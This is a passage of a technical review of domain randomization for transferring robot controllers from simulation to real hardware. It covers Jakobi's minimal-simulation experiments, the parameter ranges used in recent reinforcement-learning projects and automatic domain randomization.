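The argument is weakest in assuming that the designer can list all the implementation aspects. If a made-up feature is missing from the list, it stays the same in every trial, and a controller can depend on it without lowering its score. Jakobi acknowledges that identifying these features is the hardest part of making them unreliable, because most are accidental by-products of the modeling and can be hard to spot.

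Even the small T-maze simulator had features that did not vary. The method requires every part of the base set to vary, including the light sensors, but the simulated readings always fell from about 450 in ordinary light to about 100 in the beam. Only the noise around those levels changed, and its strength stayed the same, despite Jakobi's own advice to vary it. These omissions did no visible harm, probably because the two light levels were so far apart that a network could distinguish them without depending on the exact value of either. A much brighter room or a weaker lamp might have caused trouble.

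Because of the jump between the two corridors, the far wall could come into the simulated robot's range from one step to the next. In a real maze, it comes into range gradually as the robot approaches the junction. A network might therefore have learned to turn only when it detected a sudden change in its readings. Jakobi does not list the jump as an implementation aspect, but varying the corridor width dealt with much of the problem. In a wide corridor, the far wall was still out of range after the jump, so the robot had to approach it gradually. If the program drew widths and sensor limits evenly from their ranges, this happened in nearly three trials out of five. A network that needed the sudden change would have failed in most of those trials.

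Here, varying one feature stopped a controller from exploiting another. That is a good reason to vary more features than seem necessary, but a designer cannot count on this effect. When a controller fails on the real robot, one can always say that the designer missed a feature or varied one too little, so a single failure cannot refute the hypothesis. Jakobi presents the hypothesis as a method to judge by its usefulness, not as a statement that an experiment could prove or disprove.

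The method is most convincing when the simulator is small. A designer can read 300 lines of code and judge whether each constant describes the real robot. That is much harder with a general physics engine, which has many settings that are part of its calculation method, such as the time step length or how strongly it corrects small errors in the joints. The contact settings that let the simulated Open Ant slide forward were of this kind.

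*The value of information and the emergence of communication* took the more traditional precaution of checking the simulator first. The researchers rebuilt the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in a physics engine and verified each component before using it. Such checks can remove errors and so reduce the amount of variation needed. They help less with interactions between components, or with features that nobody regards as components.

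Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) point out in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that it is hard to know how to add noise when evolving gaits for legged robots. They propose instead that the search use a function that scores each candidate solution by how well its simulation is likely to match reality. The designer then needs some information about where the simulator can be trusted, but not a complete list of its errors.

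Another way to avoid the list is to vary the controller instead of the simulator. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton evolved networks that made a simulated four-legged robot climb over a wall toward a target. In some runs, the program added small random errors to the network's connection weights each time it built a network from its genes, and kept them for the whole trial. Stanton hoped that a controller that tolerated changes in its own weights would also tolerate changes in its environment. This is much easier to set up than Jakobi's method, because the same kind of noise works for any task.

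Stanton then varied the ground friction at random between trials, which had not been done during evolution. Controllers that had evolved without weight noise performed worse than they had at the usual friction, while those that had evolved with it showed no significant change. With varied friction, a result from the second group beat one from the first about 76 percent of the time. The figure was already about 75 percent at the usual friction, so most of the advantage came from generally better controllers, not from a special tolerance of varied friction. The reported p-values, below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, are far smaller than Stanton's rank test could produce from 20 independent runs per condition, so the analysis must have counted repeated trials of the same controllers as independent.

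Friction is a real interaction that the simulator models imperfectly, so the experiment is at best evidence of base set robustness. It does not test exclusivity, because the physics engine used the same time step and joint-correction setting in every trial, and a gait that depended on them could still have tolerated the weight noise.

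## Setting ranges from known modeling errors

A designer who follows Jakobi's advice varies each modeled interaction by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong. A list of the robot's faults is a good basis for estimating these amounts. Jakobi used such a list to set ranges for a robot at the University of Sussex that had a warped mirror and loose drive belts. The first searches in that experiment failed because there was too much variation.

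The robot hangs from an overhead frame, or gantry, whose motors slide it around a rectangular arena. A camera inside the robot points straight down at a tilted mirror, which turns to show the view in the direction the robot is facing. Software converts left and right wheel commands into movements of the frame, so a controller can drive the robot as if it were a small wheeled vehicle with a camera on top.

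The arena was 150 cm long and 100 cm wide, with black walls 22.5 cm high. One long wall had a triangle and a near-square of white paper on it, both 20 cm wide and as tall as the wall. The robot had to drive to the triangle and not the square while overhead lamps switched on and off at different rates.

### From faults to ranges

The mirror was slightly warped and not quite at the intended 45 degrees. Objects therefore looked different in different parts of the image, and they seemed to change shape and drift upward as the robot approached them. The drive's rollers slid along their rails instead of rolling, with more friction in some places than in others, and its belts were so loose that rapid commands could get lost. As a result, the robot could not hold a steady speed or accelerate and brake evenly.

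For each trial, the simulator drew a value from each of these ranges:

| Known fault | What the simulator varied | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, warped mirror | Vertical angle at which every pixel looks out | −1 to −8 degrees |
| Misaligned, warped mirror | Horizontal angle at which every pixel looks out | −3 to +3 degrees |
| Misaligned, warped mirror | Horizontal position of each corner of the two shapes | up to 5 cm either way |
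| Sliding rollers, loose belts | Momentum term | 1 to 4 |
| Sliding rollers, loose belts | Offset to wheel speed | −0.5 to +0.5 cm/s |

The vertical range lies entirely on one side of zero. If every pixel's line of sight points too low, objects appear too high in the image, which matches the upward drift. Half the draws from a range centered on zero would have produced mirrors tilted the wrong way. A designer who knows the direction of an error should center the range on the likely error rather than the ideal value.

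These few degrees greatly change what the robot sees. The mirror is about 19.5 cm above the floor. From 80 cm away, a pixel that should point straight ahead points at a spot about 18 cm up the wall with the smallest offset, where the triangle is roughly 4 cm wide, and about 8 cm up with the largest, where it is roughly 13 cm wide. A controller therefore could not rely on the triangle having a particular width at a given pixel's level.

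The corner shifts are larger still. Each side of the triangle normally leans by 10 cm from the bottom of the wall to the top. A side of the square could lean just as far if its top corner moved the maximum 5 cm one way and its bottom corner moved 5 cm the other. Such draws must have been rare, but a little more variation would have started to erase the difference between the shapes that the robot had to tell apart.

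The momentum term, m, sets how quickly the simulated wheels respond. If v is a wheel's current speed and u is the speed that the controller has commanded, then at every step, or tenth of a second, the speed changes by

δv = (u − v)/m

With m = 1, the wheel reaches the commanded speed in one step. With m = 4, it closes a quarter of the remaining gap each step, so it takes 0.8 seconds to close 90 percent of the initial gap.

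An earlier description of the hardware suggests that this range was about right. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, reported that the motors took about two seconds to reach a full speed of about 20 cm/s. Jakobi's controllers could command only about 8 cm/s. At the same acceleration, reaching that speed would take a little over 0.8 seconds, close to the slow end of the range. This assumes that the motor settings had not changed in the meantime.

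The speed offset makes the robot veer, as it did in the T-maze simulator. In the worst case the drift reaches about 76 degrees over a 20-second trial, so the controller has to keep correcting the robot's course using vision.

Jakobi gives the faults and the ranges but no measurements to connect them, so the ranges are best read as informed estimates. The real robot also often stopped in the middle of a run, but the simulator did not include these breakdowns, so they have no range. Leaving them out was reasonable, since no controller can drive a robot whose motors have jammed.

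### Pixels under flickering lights

The lamps posed a harder modeling problem than the mirror. Each visual input to the network was the brightness of a single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 15, and evolution chose which pixels to use. Under the flickering lamps, Jakobi could not predict the brightness of a pixel even when he knew exactly where in the arena it was looking. He could still give limits that held almost all the time:

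- a pixel looking at a black wall returns a value from 0 to 13
- a pixel looking at the triangle or the square returns a value from 14 to 15
- a pixel looking at the floor or ceiling can return anything from 0 to 15

The first two rules were the only visual rules in the base set. They are enough to distinguish white paper from black wall without modeling the lamps, shadows or reflections.

The method of generating values within these limits was an implementation aspect, so the simulator picked one of three methods for each trial. In the first, each pixel had its own random value, which changed every two seconds on average, regardless of what the robot did. In the second, the values changed only when the robot had turned by some angle of up to 50 degrees. In the third, all pixels pointing at the same kind of surface shared one value, which stayed constant throughout the trial.

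Each method rules out something that a controller could learn from the others. Under the first method, brightness changes even when the robot stands still, so a change is not a reliable sign that the robot has turned. Under the second, the flicker stops whenever the robot drives straight. Under the third, there is no flicker, apart from a random error of up to 1.2 units that the simulator added to every pixel at every step.

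Pixels showing the floor or ceiling also got their values by these methods, but from the full scale, so their brightness carried no information about the shapes. Jakobi did this deliberately, because if a controller had come to rely on the floor, he would have had to model it realistically. This made most of the image useless to the controller when the robot was a meter from the wall, since at that distance the wall fills only about 13 of the image's 50 degrees from top to bottom.

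### Two hundred trials on the real robot

A controller's fitness was its average score over eight simulated trials, two from each of four starting positions, with the triangle on the left in one and on the right in the other. The score depended on how close to the triangle the robot finished. Evolving a reliable controller took nearly 6,000 generations, or about 12 hours on a workstation. The same trials would have taken more than three years on the real robot.

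The resulting network turned the robot in a tight clockwise circle. When the square came into view, the robot turned faster until it could no longer see the square. When the triangle came into view, the robot drove toward it, correcting its course on the way.

Jakobi ran this network on the real robot 200 times with all the lamps flickering. The robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. If the trials are treated as a random sample, 195 successes in 200 are compatible with a true success rate between about 94 and 99 percent. The hardware kept jamming and the software kept crashing, so someone had to watch the test and restart it. The 200 trials presumably exclude the runs that broke down.

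One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and blocking the light with his body. Another, in which the robot drove into a wall, has no clear explanation. The other three began at the same starting position, the one farthest from the triangle when the triangle was on the left. In each, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn, kept spinning, and ran out of time. The test cycled through four starting positions, so the robot failed in 3 of about 25 trials from that position, or about 12 percent, compared with an overall failure rate of about 5 percent.

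Harvey and colleagues had evolved controllers for a very similar task directly on the gantry robot, without a simulator. According to Jakobi, who heard the figure from Husbands in person, these controllers were about 80 percent reliable in the right lighting. They failed if someone opened the blinds during the day and failed completely under the flickering lamps.

Harvey and colleagues had themselves noticed that controllers that worked well by day did not work at night under artificial light, and vice versa. They were not surprised, because testing each controller took only about three minutes, and daylight barely changes in that time. Evolution on the real robot had avoided the reality gap, but the controllers had still come to depend on lighting that stayed the same in every trial.

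The improvement from 80 to 97.5 percent can't be credited to the variation, because too much else had changed. The earlier controllers used a different type of network, and each of their visual inputs averaged the brightness over a patch of the image instead of reading one pixel. The earlier search was also much smaller. Jakobi says it took about 36 hours, enough to test some 720 controllers at three minutes each, while the simulator tested about 600,000. As with the T-maze, Jakobi reports no control run without the variation.

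### When the ranges are too wide for the search

Jakobi had wanted a more direct comparison with the earlier experiment, so he first rebuilt its networks, search algorithm and fitness function and ran them in the new simulator. Repeated runs produced no reliable controller. He took this to mean that the original networks could not be robust enough to handle so much variation, and he changed both the networks and the search.

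Later work makes that explanation doubtful. In *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998) reported using a minimal simulation to evolve successful controllers for the same task with the original type of network. To count as successful, a controller had to guide the real robot to the triangle in at least 30 trials in a row under the flickering lamps. So the original type of network could do the task, and the earlier failures may have come from the search.

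The time needed varied widely with the type of network. The original type and the one that replaced it both took 6,000 generations or more. A newer type, in which some units release a simulated gas that changes how nearby units respond, often took fewer than 500. The comparison is rough because Jakobi and colleagues had only 5 to 15 runs of each type and did not keep the genetic encoding and search algorithm the same throughout. Even so, there is clearly no fixed width at which a range becomes too wide, since the same variation can make one search fail and cause little trouble for another.

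A failed run is therefore a poor reason to narrow the ranges immediately. Cutting the mirror's vertical range from seven degrees to two would make the task easier, but it wouldn't make the real mirror any straighter. A better first step is to repeat the search with every parameter fixed. If that run also fails, the variation is not the main problem. If it succeeds, the designer can try a longer search or a different network. Measuring the mirror's angle to within a degree would also help by justifying a narrower range.

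### An eight-legged robot with no added variation

Some modeling errors need no range, because a successful controller never enters the situations where they occur. Jakobi relied on this with the eight-legged robot, which had two motors in each leg. It had to walk forward, turn away from objects that its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything that touched its bumpers or whiskers. Sixteen motors pushing against each other and the floor are very hard to simulate, but the model had to be accurate only when the robot walked well.

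The simulator contained almost no physics. To find the speed of one side of the robot, it multiplied the distance each leg moved by a number between 0 and 1, which was larger the lower the leg was, and added up the results. Suppose that two legs on one side are low, with a weight of 0.8, and push the body forward by 0.1 units each. The other two are high, with a weight of 0.2, and swing the opposite way by the same distance. The side then moves forward by

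0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12

This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air cannot push the robot in either direction. But a controller gets the highest speed in this model by pressing the pushing legs down and lifting the returning legs as high as possible, which is also a good way for a real robot to walk. The fitness function rewarded speed in the right direction and subtracted small penalties when the robot was unstable or its belly touched the ground. A controller could therefore score well only by walking in the way the simulator modeled adequately.

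Jakobi found that this made added variation unnecessary. The real robot might walk a little faster or more jerkily than the simulated one, but it would still walk. The sensor model did contain something else that a controller could exploit, although Jakobi argued that it was too simple for that. A simulated infrared sensor always read 255 with nothing in range and 200 with an object nearby, whereas a real sensor's reading depends on the distance. A network that responded only to readings very close to 200 would have scored perfectly in simulation and missed many real objects.

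Reliable controllers evolved in practically every run, within about 3,500 generations. Jakobi states that they worked on the real robot but gives no figures for controllers tested, trials or failures. He explains that the legs had no position sensors and that a printed paper cannot show video, but he could have counted collisions without either. This evidence for transfer is much weaker than the gantry robot's 200 scored trials, and it cannot support the case for randomization because Jakobi added none.

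A programming error complicates the explanation further. In some early runs, it caused the simulator to apply the penalty for instability in effect at random, yet the evolved controllers still walked satisfactorily on the real robot. The penalty was meant to help restrict controllers to walking that the simulator could model. Either the rest of the fitness function was enough to restrict them, or the real robot could tolerate more instability than the designer expected.

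This shortcut suits only some tasks. Jakobi acknowledges that designers often cannot tell in advance which movements a successful robot will make, and that those movements may be no easier to model than others. The shortcut would also have failed for the gantry robot, because the warped mirror and loose belts affect even a perfect approach to the triangle.

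## Ranges chosen by hand in deep reinforcement learning

Jakobi could justify most of his ranges for the gantry robot by pointing to a known fault in it. Engineers who train policies with deep reinforcement learning usually vary more parameters and explain their choices less, often with a single table in an appendix. The few who have compared ranges of different widths found that policies did best with moderate variation.

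### From random textures to random physics

Domain randomization first drew attention in deep learning as a way to train vision systems. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues used only simulated images, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, to train a network to locate objects. According to He and Xu, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters, and a robot could grasp them.

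In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomized mass, friction, damping and delay in simulation, and the resulting policy pushed objects on a real robot without further training. That year, Tan and colleagues found that randomizing physics alone was not enough for a four-legged robot. They first had to improve their model of its motors, and then randomized only what was still uncertain.

In 2018, OpenAI randomized both the images and the physics in simulation to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. It also ran the kind of control that Jakobi's experiments lacked, training policies with some of the randomizations left out and testing them on the physical hand. The policy trained without any randomization did far worse than the one trained with all of them, and leaving out only the physics randomization also made performance substantially worse.

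### What varies, and when the simulator draws it

Most current work on physical skills varies the robot's mass and center of mass, ground friction, motor strength and delay, and sensor errors. For robots with cameras, engineers may also vary the camera's view. For example, *SSR* (2026), which studies humanoids that cross difficult terrain, shifts the simulated depth camera by up to a centimeter and tilts it by up to a degree during training.

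Motor variation often takes the form of changed gains. Many policies output a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns it into a torque:

τ = kₚ(q* − q) − k_d v

Here q* is the target angle, q the actual angle and v the joint's speed. The stiffness gain kₚ sets how hard the motor pulls toward the target, and the damping gain k_d sets how strongly it resists motion. Scaling the gains changes how sharply the simulated joint responds to the same command.

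The timing of the draws varies too. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot to ride mountain-bike trails, and their simulator made draws at three different times. It drew ground friction and mass once, at startup, and joint friction and a small outside force at each reset, when a new trial began. During a trial, it also pushed the robot every 2 to 12 seconds by suddenly changing its velocity.

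Training ran 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel, and each copy kept the friction and mass drawn for it at startup, so the policy had to do well on average across thousands of values. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) also fixes object mass and friction for each copy. *GOTT* (2026), a method for training robot hands to handle objects, redraws every physical parameter at every reset. Redrawing keeps producing new combinations. This matters more as the number of parameters grows, because a few thousand fixed draws cover only a small share of the possible combinations of ten parameters.

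Some disturbances also grow during training. In *Whole-Body Dexterity*, the simulator leaves the object undisturbed for the first 2,000 training iterations, then steadily raises the maximum push to 20 newtons over the next 8,000. This gives the policy time to learn the basic skill before the pushes begin.

How values are drawn from a range matters as well as its endpoints, as Jenelten and colleagues noticed with friction. Static friction, which acts on an object at rest, is at least as high as dynamic friction, which acts on a sliding object. The team's simulation software drew both values from 0.5 to 1.2 and lowered the dynamic value to the static one whenever it came out higher. Because the draws were independent, this happened half the time, leaving half of the simulated surfaces with equal static and dynamic friction. They fixed this by drawing the dynamic value first and then choosing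 a static value above it.

### Four sets of ranges and their results

Four projects report both their ranges and the outcome on a real robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* used TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid, and its policies collapsed when the test simulator added springs to the joints. The second project used the bicycle robot. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a motorized cart to swing a hanging pendulum upright. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) trained racing drones of two sizes to fly through gates.

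| Robot | Main ranges | Basis for the ranges | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*) | Link mass and ground friction 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal; motor strength 0.8 to 1.2 times; delay 0 to 10 ms; pushes up to 0.5 m/s | Adapted from earlier work, then compared with a narrower and a wider set | Walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor; fell on a soft gym mat in every training run |
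| Bicycle robot (Jenelten and colleagues) | Ground friction 0.5 to 1.2; mass 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal; center of mass ±3 cm; pushes up to 0.6 m/s | Trial and error, including outdoor tests | Covered a kilometer-long trail in six separate runs |
| Cart and pendulum (Xu and Tran) | Three motor properties, each ±5% | Sensitivity analysis, then comparison with broader sets | Swung the pendulum up and balanced it, typically in 15 to 40 seconds |
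| Racing drones (*One Net to Rule Them All*) | Several levels of randomization, from 0 to 30% | Comparison in real flights | Best at 10%; missed the gates at 0% |

All but two of the bicycle robot's 79 runs over four days on the trail ended in a fall. The humanoid's failure on the mat shows that a wide range of masses and friction values may help little with a different kind of change, such as a floor that gives way underfoot.

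### Why both too little and too much variation hurt

Wide ranges can make a policy overcautious. Suppose a robot's motors have strength k, with a nominal value of 1, and the policy chooses an effort u. The robot moves at speed ku, which is also its score, but if ku exceeds 1 it falls and scores nothing. When k is always 1, the best effort is 1. If k instead varies evenly between 1 − w and 1 + w, the best average score comes from

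u = 1/(1 + w)

This is the greatest effort at which the robot does not fall even with the strongest motors. With any more effort, the loss from falls outweighs the gain in speed.

Suppose the real motors have a strength of 1.1. A policy trained with w = 0.05 chooses an effort of about 0.95, which gives a speed of 1.05, and the robot falls. With w = 0.1 it moves at exactly 1, the fastest safe speed. With w = 0.2 the speed drops to 0.92, and with w = 0.6 to 0.69. The range has to include the real value, but widening it further reduces performance.

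A policy with memory can avoid some of this loss in performance by estimating k from the robot's response to recent commands. For example, Lee (2026) notes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that such a policy can infer a slowly changing payload if its recent sensor readings contain enough information. Without that information, the policy has to compromise between the possible values.

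The humanoid project compared three widths:

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link mass (times nominal) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Forward-speed error | 0.3452 m/s | 0.2013 m/s | 0.2651 m/s |

The error is the root-mean-square difference between commanded and actual speed. It was about 32 percent higher with the wide ranges than with the reference ranges, and 71 percent higher with the narrow ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

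These errors were almost certainly measured in simulation. The researchers do not say so directly, but they report the same 0.2013 m/s for the reference policy in the MuJoCo simulator with all parameters at nominal values. They trained the policies in a different simulator, Isaac Gym. That may explain why narrow ranges did so badly even at nominal values, since two simulators can calculate contacts and joint forces differently from the same settings. The researchers attribute the loss from wide ranges to conservative behavior, as in the motor strength example.

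The four decimal places overstate the precision of the comparison. In another simulated test with nominal parameters, policies trained with the reference ranges averaged 0.42 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s. An average shortfall of 0.38 m/s is incompatible with a root-mean-square error of 0.20 m/s, so the two tests must have differed. The unexplained difference in error between the tests is larger than the gap between any two of the three sets of ranges.

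The racing drones provide better evidence because they were tested in real flight. Each policy made three 12-second flights, starting with a full battery and ending with a nearly empty one. The reward rose as randomization fell from 30 to 10 percent, but at zero the drone no longer passed through the gates. The gap between simulated and real rewards also widened as randomization decreased. The most heavily randomized policy was therefore best by the stricter standard of transfer, which requires similar scores in simulation and reality, but the policy with 10 percent randomization was the best choice for winning a race.

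### A cart that worked with only three random parameters

Xu and Tran used two policies, one to swing the pendulum up and one to keep it balanced. The balancing policy worked on the real cart without domain randomization, evidently because the model was accurate enough for small movements near the upright position. The first swing-up policy, also trained without randomization, switched the motor back and forth at close to full voltage and broke a wheel in about two seconds. After adding a filter to smooth the motor commands, they trained more swing-up policies.

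They first calculated how strongly each parameter affected the simulated motion, then chose to randomize three with low to moderate influence: the inertia of the motor's rotor, its torque constant and its back-EMF constant, which relates motor speed to the voltage that opposes the supply. They also tried broader sets. In the randomized runs below, the ranges grew from zero over at most the first few hundred trials.

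| Randomized parameters | Range | Simulated successes under severe disturbance | Real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 82 and 83 of 100 (two policies) | Failed |
| Three motor properties | ±5% | 100 of 100 | Worked |
| The same three and hinge damping | ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| All physical parameters | ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |

All of these policies succeeded in every simulated trial without disturbances, so an ordinary simulation score would not have identified the one that worked. The number of parameters, the width of the ranges and the length of the gradual increase all changed between runs, and there was only one policy for each setting. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the fourth parameter or the wider ranges caused the trouble, or whether the successful run was lucky.

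Some of the variation was also physically implausible. An ordinary direct-current motor's torque constant and back-EMF constant are equal in SI units, and Xu and Tran list the same nominal value for both. If the simulator draws them separately, it creates motors that could not exist. With ranges of ±5 percent, one constant can exceed the other by about 11 percent, and with ±10 percent by about 22 percent. Lee warns that inconsistent combinations can cause a policy to learn the wrong behavior. It would be better to draw one value and use it for both.

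### A few wide ranges for the bicycle robot

Jenelten and colleagues deliberately randomized substantially fewer parameters than earlier work on the same robot, but varied the remaining ones over wider intervals. They found this easier to tune. They left out the motor gains because varying them had no clear benefit and did not improve success on the real robot.

They also removed one possible simulator exploit without using randomization. The physics engine enforced speed limits on the simulated joints by applying artificial forces, which a policy could have learned to use, so the team switched the limits off. When an engineer knows about a false force and can remove it, removing it is better than training a policy to tolerate it.

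To see what the variation contributed, the team compared a policy trained in the usual way with one trained without randomization or sensor noise. They tested both on simulated trails at five levels of difficulty, with 4,000 simulated robots per level. The usual policy averaged about 2.7 m/s and the other about 2.6 m/s. Averaged over the five levels, the usual policy survived 89 percent of the time and the other 94 percent. On the physical robot, policies trained without randomization or noise vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

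A designer who chose by survival rate in simulation would have picked the policy that could not ride at all. But the test does not show which kind of variation mattered, because the team removed the sensor noise and the random physics together. The strong vibration could easily have come from a policy that had learned to react to tiny changes in noiseless sensor readings, in which case adding sensor noise alone might have prevented it.

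The team widened the ranges slightly before the last of the four test days. The distance the robot covered before falling that day did not differ significantly from the distances on the first and third days, so there is no sign that the change helped. Other parts of the system also changed between test days, which would have made a small benefit hard to detect.

### A drone that balances a pole

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, compared two training runs for a simulated four-rotor drone that had to balance a pendulum, one with fixed physical parameters and one with random ones. In the random run, the simulator scaled the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times independently by factors between 0.9 and 1.1, and drew new factors every ten episodes.

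They then tested both policies on 1,000 episodes with randomized parameters. The policy trained with fixed parameters earned an average reward of 439.89 (standard deviation 175.97), and the one trained with random parameters earned 642.97 (standard deviation 232.07). The second average was 46 percent higher, but the scores overlapped a lot. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, the policy trained with random parameters would score higher in about 76 percent of randomly paired episodes.

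With 1,000 episodes, the difference between these two averages is far too large to be due to chance differences between episodes. But chance in training could still have made one policy unusually good or the other unusually bad, and only repeated training runs could rule that out. The test also suited the randomized policy, which had trained on the kind of variation it then faced. The test shows that training with ±10 percent variation helps in a simulator with similar variation. It provides no evidence about a real drone, because the project's hardware flights used a different policy for following trajectories.

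During training, the randomized policy earned less reward than the fixed one (398.45 against 427.98), which Haridevan and colleagues describe as more conservative learning. Part of the difference may be that the randomized policy was trained on harder examples, so training rewards are a poor basis for comparing the two.

### Where the numbers come from

Lee recommends measuring the robot's important properties first, then randomizing over the uncertainty that remains. In practice, engineers often use measurements to set the middle of a range but not its width. For example, *GOTT* measured the stiffness and damping gains on each physical hand, but then varied stiffness from 0.5 to 2 times the measured value and damping from 0.3 to 3 times. Those ranges seem wider than the uncertainty a careful measurement would leave.

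The humanoid's masses raise the same doubt. An engineer can weigh a robot's parts to within a few percent, yet the reference range for each link was ±40 percent. One defense of such widths is that variation in one parameter can stand in for errors elsewhere. For a single joint with inertia I, acceleration a and motor torque τ, the simulator calculates Ia = τ. If the true inertia is larger by ΔI, then (I + ΔI)a = τ, which rearranges to

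Ia = τ − ΔI·a

The error therefore acts like an extra torque on the original joint. Training with random inertias prepares a policy for other disturbances that behave similarly. But this extra torque always depends on acceleration, whereas a spring's torque depends on the joint's angle. The humanoid researchers use a more general version of this argument to explain why varying the usual parameters, however widely, cannot reproduce every kind of modeling error.

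Some ranges describe the robot's future working conditions instead of errors in the model. *ODYSSEY* (2025), which trained a four-legged robot to handle objects, varies the mass at the end of the arm because different tasks involve different payloads. A range like this is easy to justify because the designer can list the loads the robot will carry. The bicycle robot's friction range also partly describes working conditions, because the grip of a forest trail changes with the state of the ground.

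Other ranges look inherited. Several recent humanoid projects have used strikingly similar values, among them *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025), *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026), *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) and *ViLoMan* (2026):

| Project | Ground friction | Sudden change in horizontal speed |
|---|---|---|
| *From Experts to a Generalist* | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.5 m/s |
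| *SSR* | 0.2 to 1.25 | up to 0.4 m/s |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | static 0.3 to 1.6, dynamic 0.3 to 1.2 | up to 0.5 m/s in each direction |
| *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* | static 0.3 to 1.6, dynamic 0.3 to 1.2 | up to 0.5 m/s in each direction |
| *ViLoMan* | 0.3 to 1.2 | up to 0.5 m/s in each direction |

The last three also share a vertical push of up to 0.2 m/s and a sudden roll of up to 0.52 radians per second (30 degrees per second). Separate measurements on different robots seem unlikely to produce the same round numbers. The values more likely come from shared software defaults, although none of the three gives a source for them beside its table. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* lists a range of 1 to 3 as the time between pushes, while *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* lists the same range as the duration of a push, which also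 looks like one setting passed from project to project.

Copying ranges from earlier work is a reasonable way to start, especially if the earlier robot was similar and worked. But the original engineers chose those ranges for their own simulator, and another simulator may have different flaws that a controller can exploit. Some teams do depart from the common settings. *Push the Limit* (2026), on a sprinting humanoid, uses pushes of up to 1 m/s, twice the usual value.

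Trial and error has the best record among the projects described here, because the comparisons on the drones and the cart identified settings that worked on real hardware. It also takes a lot of work and can hide the reason for a success. If an engineer keeps adjusting ten ranges until the robot walks, only two of them may matter. Measuring takes less work where it is possible. A delay, for instance, can be timed on the robot. Yet *From Experts to a Generalist* uses 20 to 40 milliseconds and the TOCABI project uses 0 to 10, and neither justifies its range with a measurement. The two robots may really differ that much, but a reader who copies either range cannot know whether it suits a third robot.

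## Ranges set by an algorithm or by real-robot data

Engineers can avoid choosing ranges by hand in two main ways. Automatic domain randomization widens the ranges during training as long as the policy keeps performing well. Fitting methods use data from the real robot to select the simulators the policy trains in. Both can save a lot of tuning, but a policy trained with either can still exploit flaws in the simulator.

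### Widening a range while the policy copes

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR). ADR was meant to replace the repeated rounds of adjusting the ranges and testing on the robot that OpenAI's earlier work on turning a block had required.

Every range starts with zero width, at a value calibrated against the real robot. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

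1. Pick a parameter at random, and either the upper or the lower edge of its range.
2. Set that parameter to the edge value and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy for one trial and add its score to a list for that edge.
4. When the list holds 240 scores, average them and empty the list.
5. If the average is 20 or more, move the edge outward by one step. If it is 10 or less, move the edge inward by one step. Otherwise leave it alone.

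The score is the number of goals that the hand reaches before it drops the object, runs out of time or gets to 50. About half of all trials test an edge in this way. In the other half, the program draws every parameter from its range, and the policy learns from both kinds of trial. (The published listing adds the step at both edges, so anyone rebuilding the algorithm has to reverse the sign for the lower one.)

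The table shows the width of a cube through three updates. The averages and the 1 mm step are invented, but the thresholds are real.

| Update | Edge tested | Average of 240 scores | Result | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper, at 57 mm | 31 | Widen | 57 to 58 mm |
| 2 | Lower, at 57 mm | 24 | Widen | 56 to 58 mm |
| 3 | Upper, at 58 mm | 8 | Narrow | 56 to 57 mm |

The policy keeps training, so it may cope with a 58 mm cube later. The low average also doesn't prove that the cube's size was the problem. The other parameters came from their own ranges, which may have widened in the meantime, so the hand may have dropped the cube because its fingers were more slippery.

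OpenAI's steps were much smaller, about 0.3 percent of the Rubik's cube's width. The final range of widths was 49 to 66 mm, with each edge roughly 50 steps from the starting value. At 240 scores per step, each edge of this one range needed at least 12,000 trials.

To summarize how far all the ranges have grown, Akkaya and colleagues use a quantity they call ADR entropy:

H = (1/d) Σ log(bᵢ − aᵢ)

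Here d is the number of parameters, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the lower and upper edges of range i. The result is the average log width in nats per dimension, which is negative when the widths are typically below one. It depends on each parameter's units (a length in millimeters gives a larger value than the same length in meters), so it is useful only for comparing runs that describe the simulator in the same way.

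### Results on a real hand in 2019

The best test of ADR used the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target orientations. Each policy ran 10 trials on the real hand and 500 in simulation with the older hand-chosen ranges.

| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | 13.8 days | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
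| ADR, same computing power | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest run | longer, with more computing power | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

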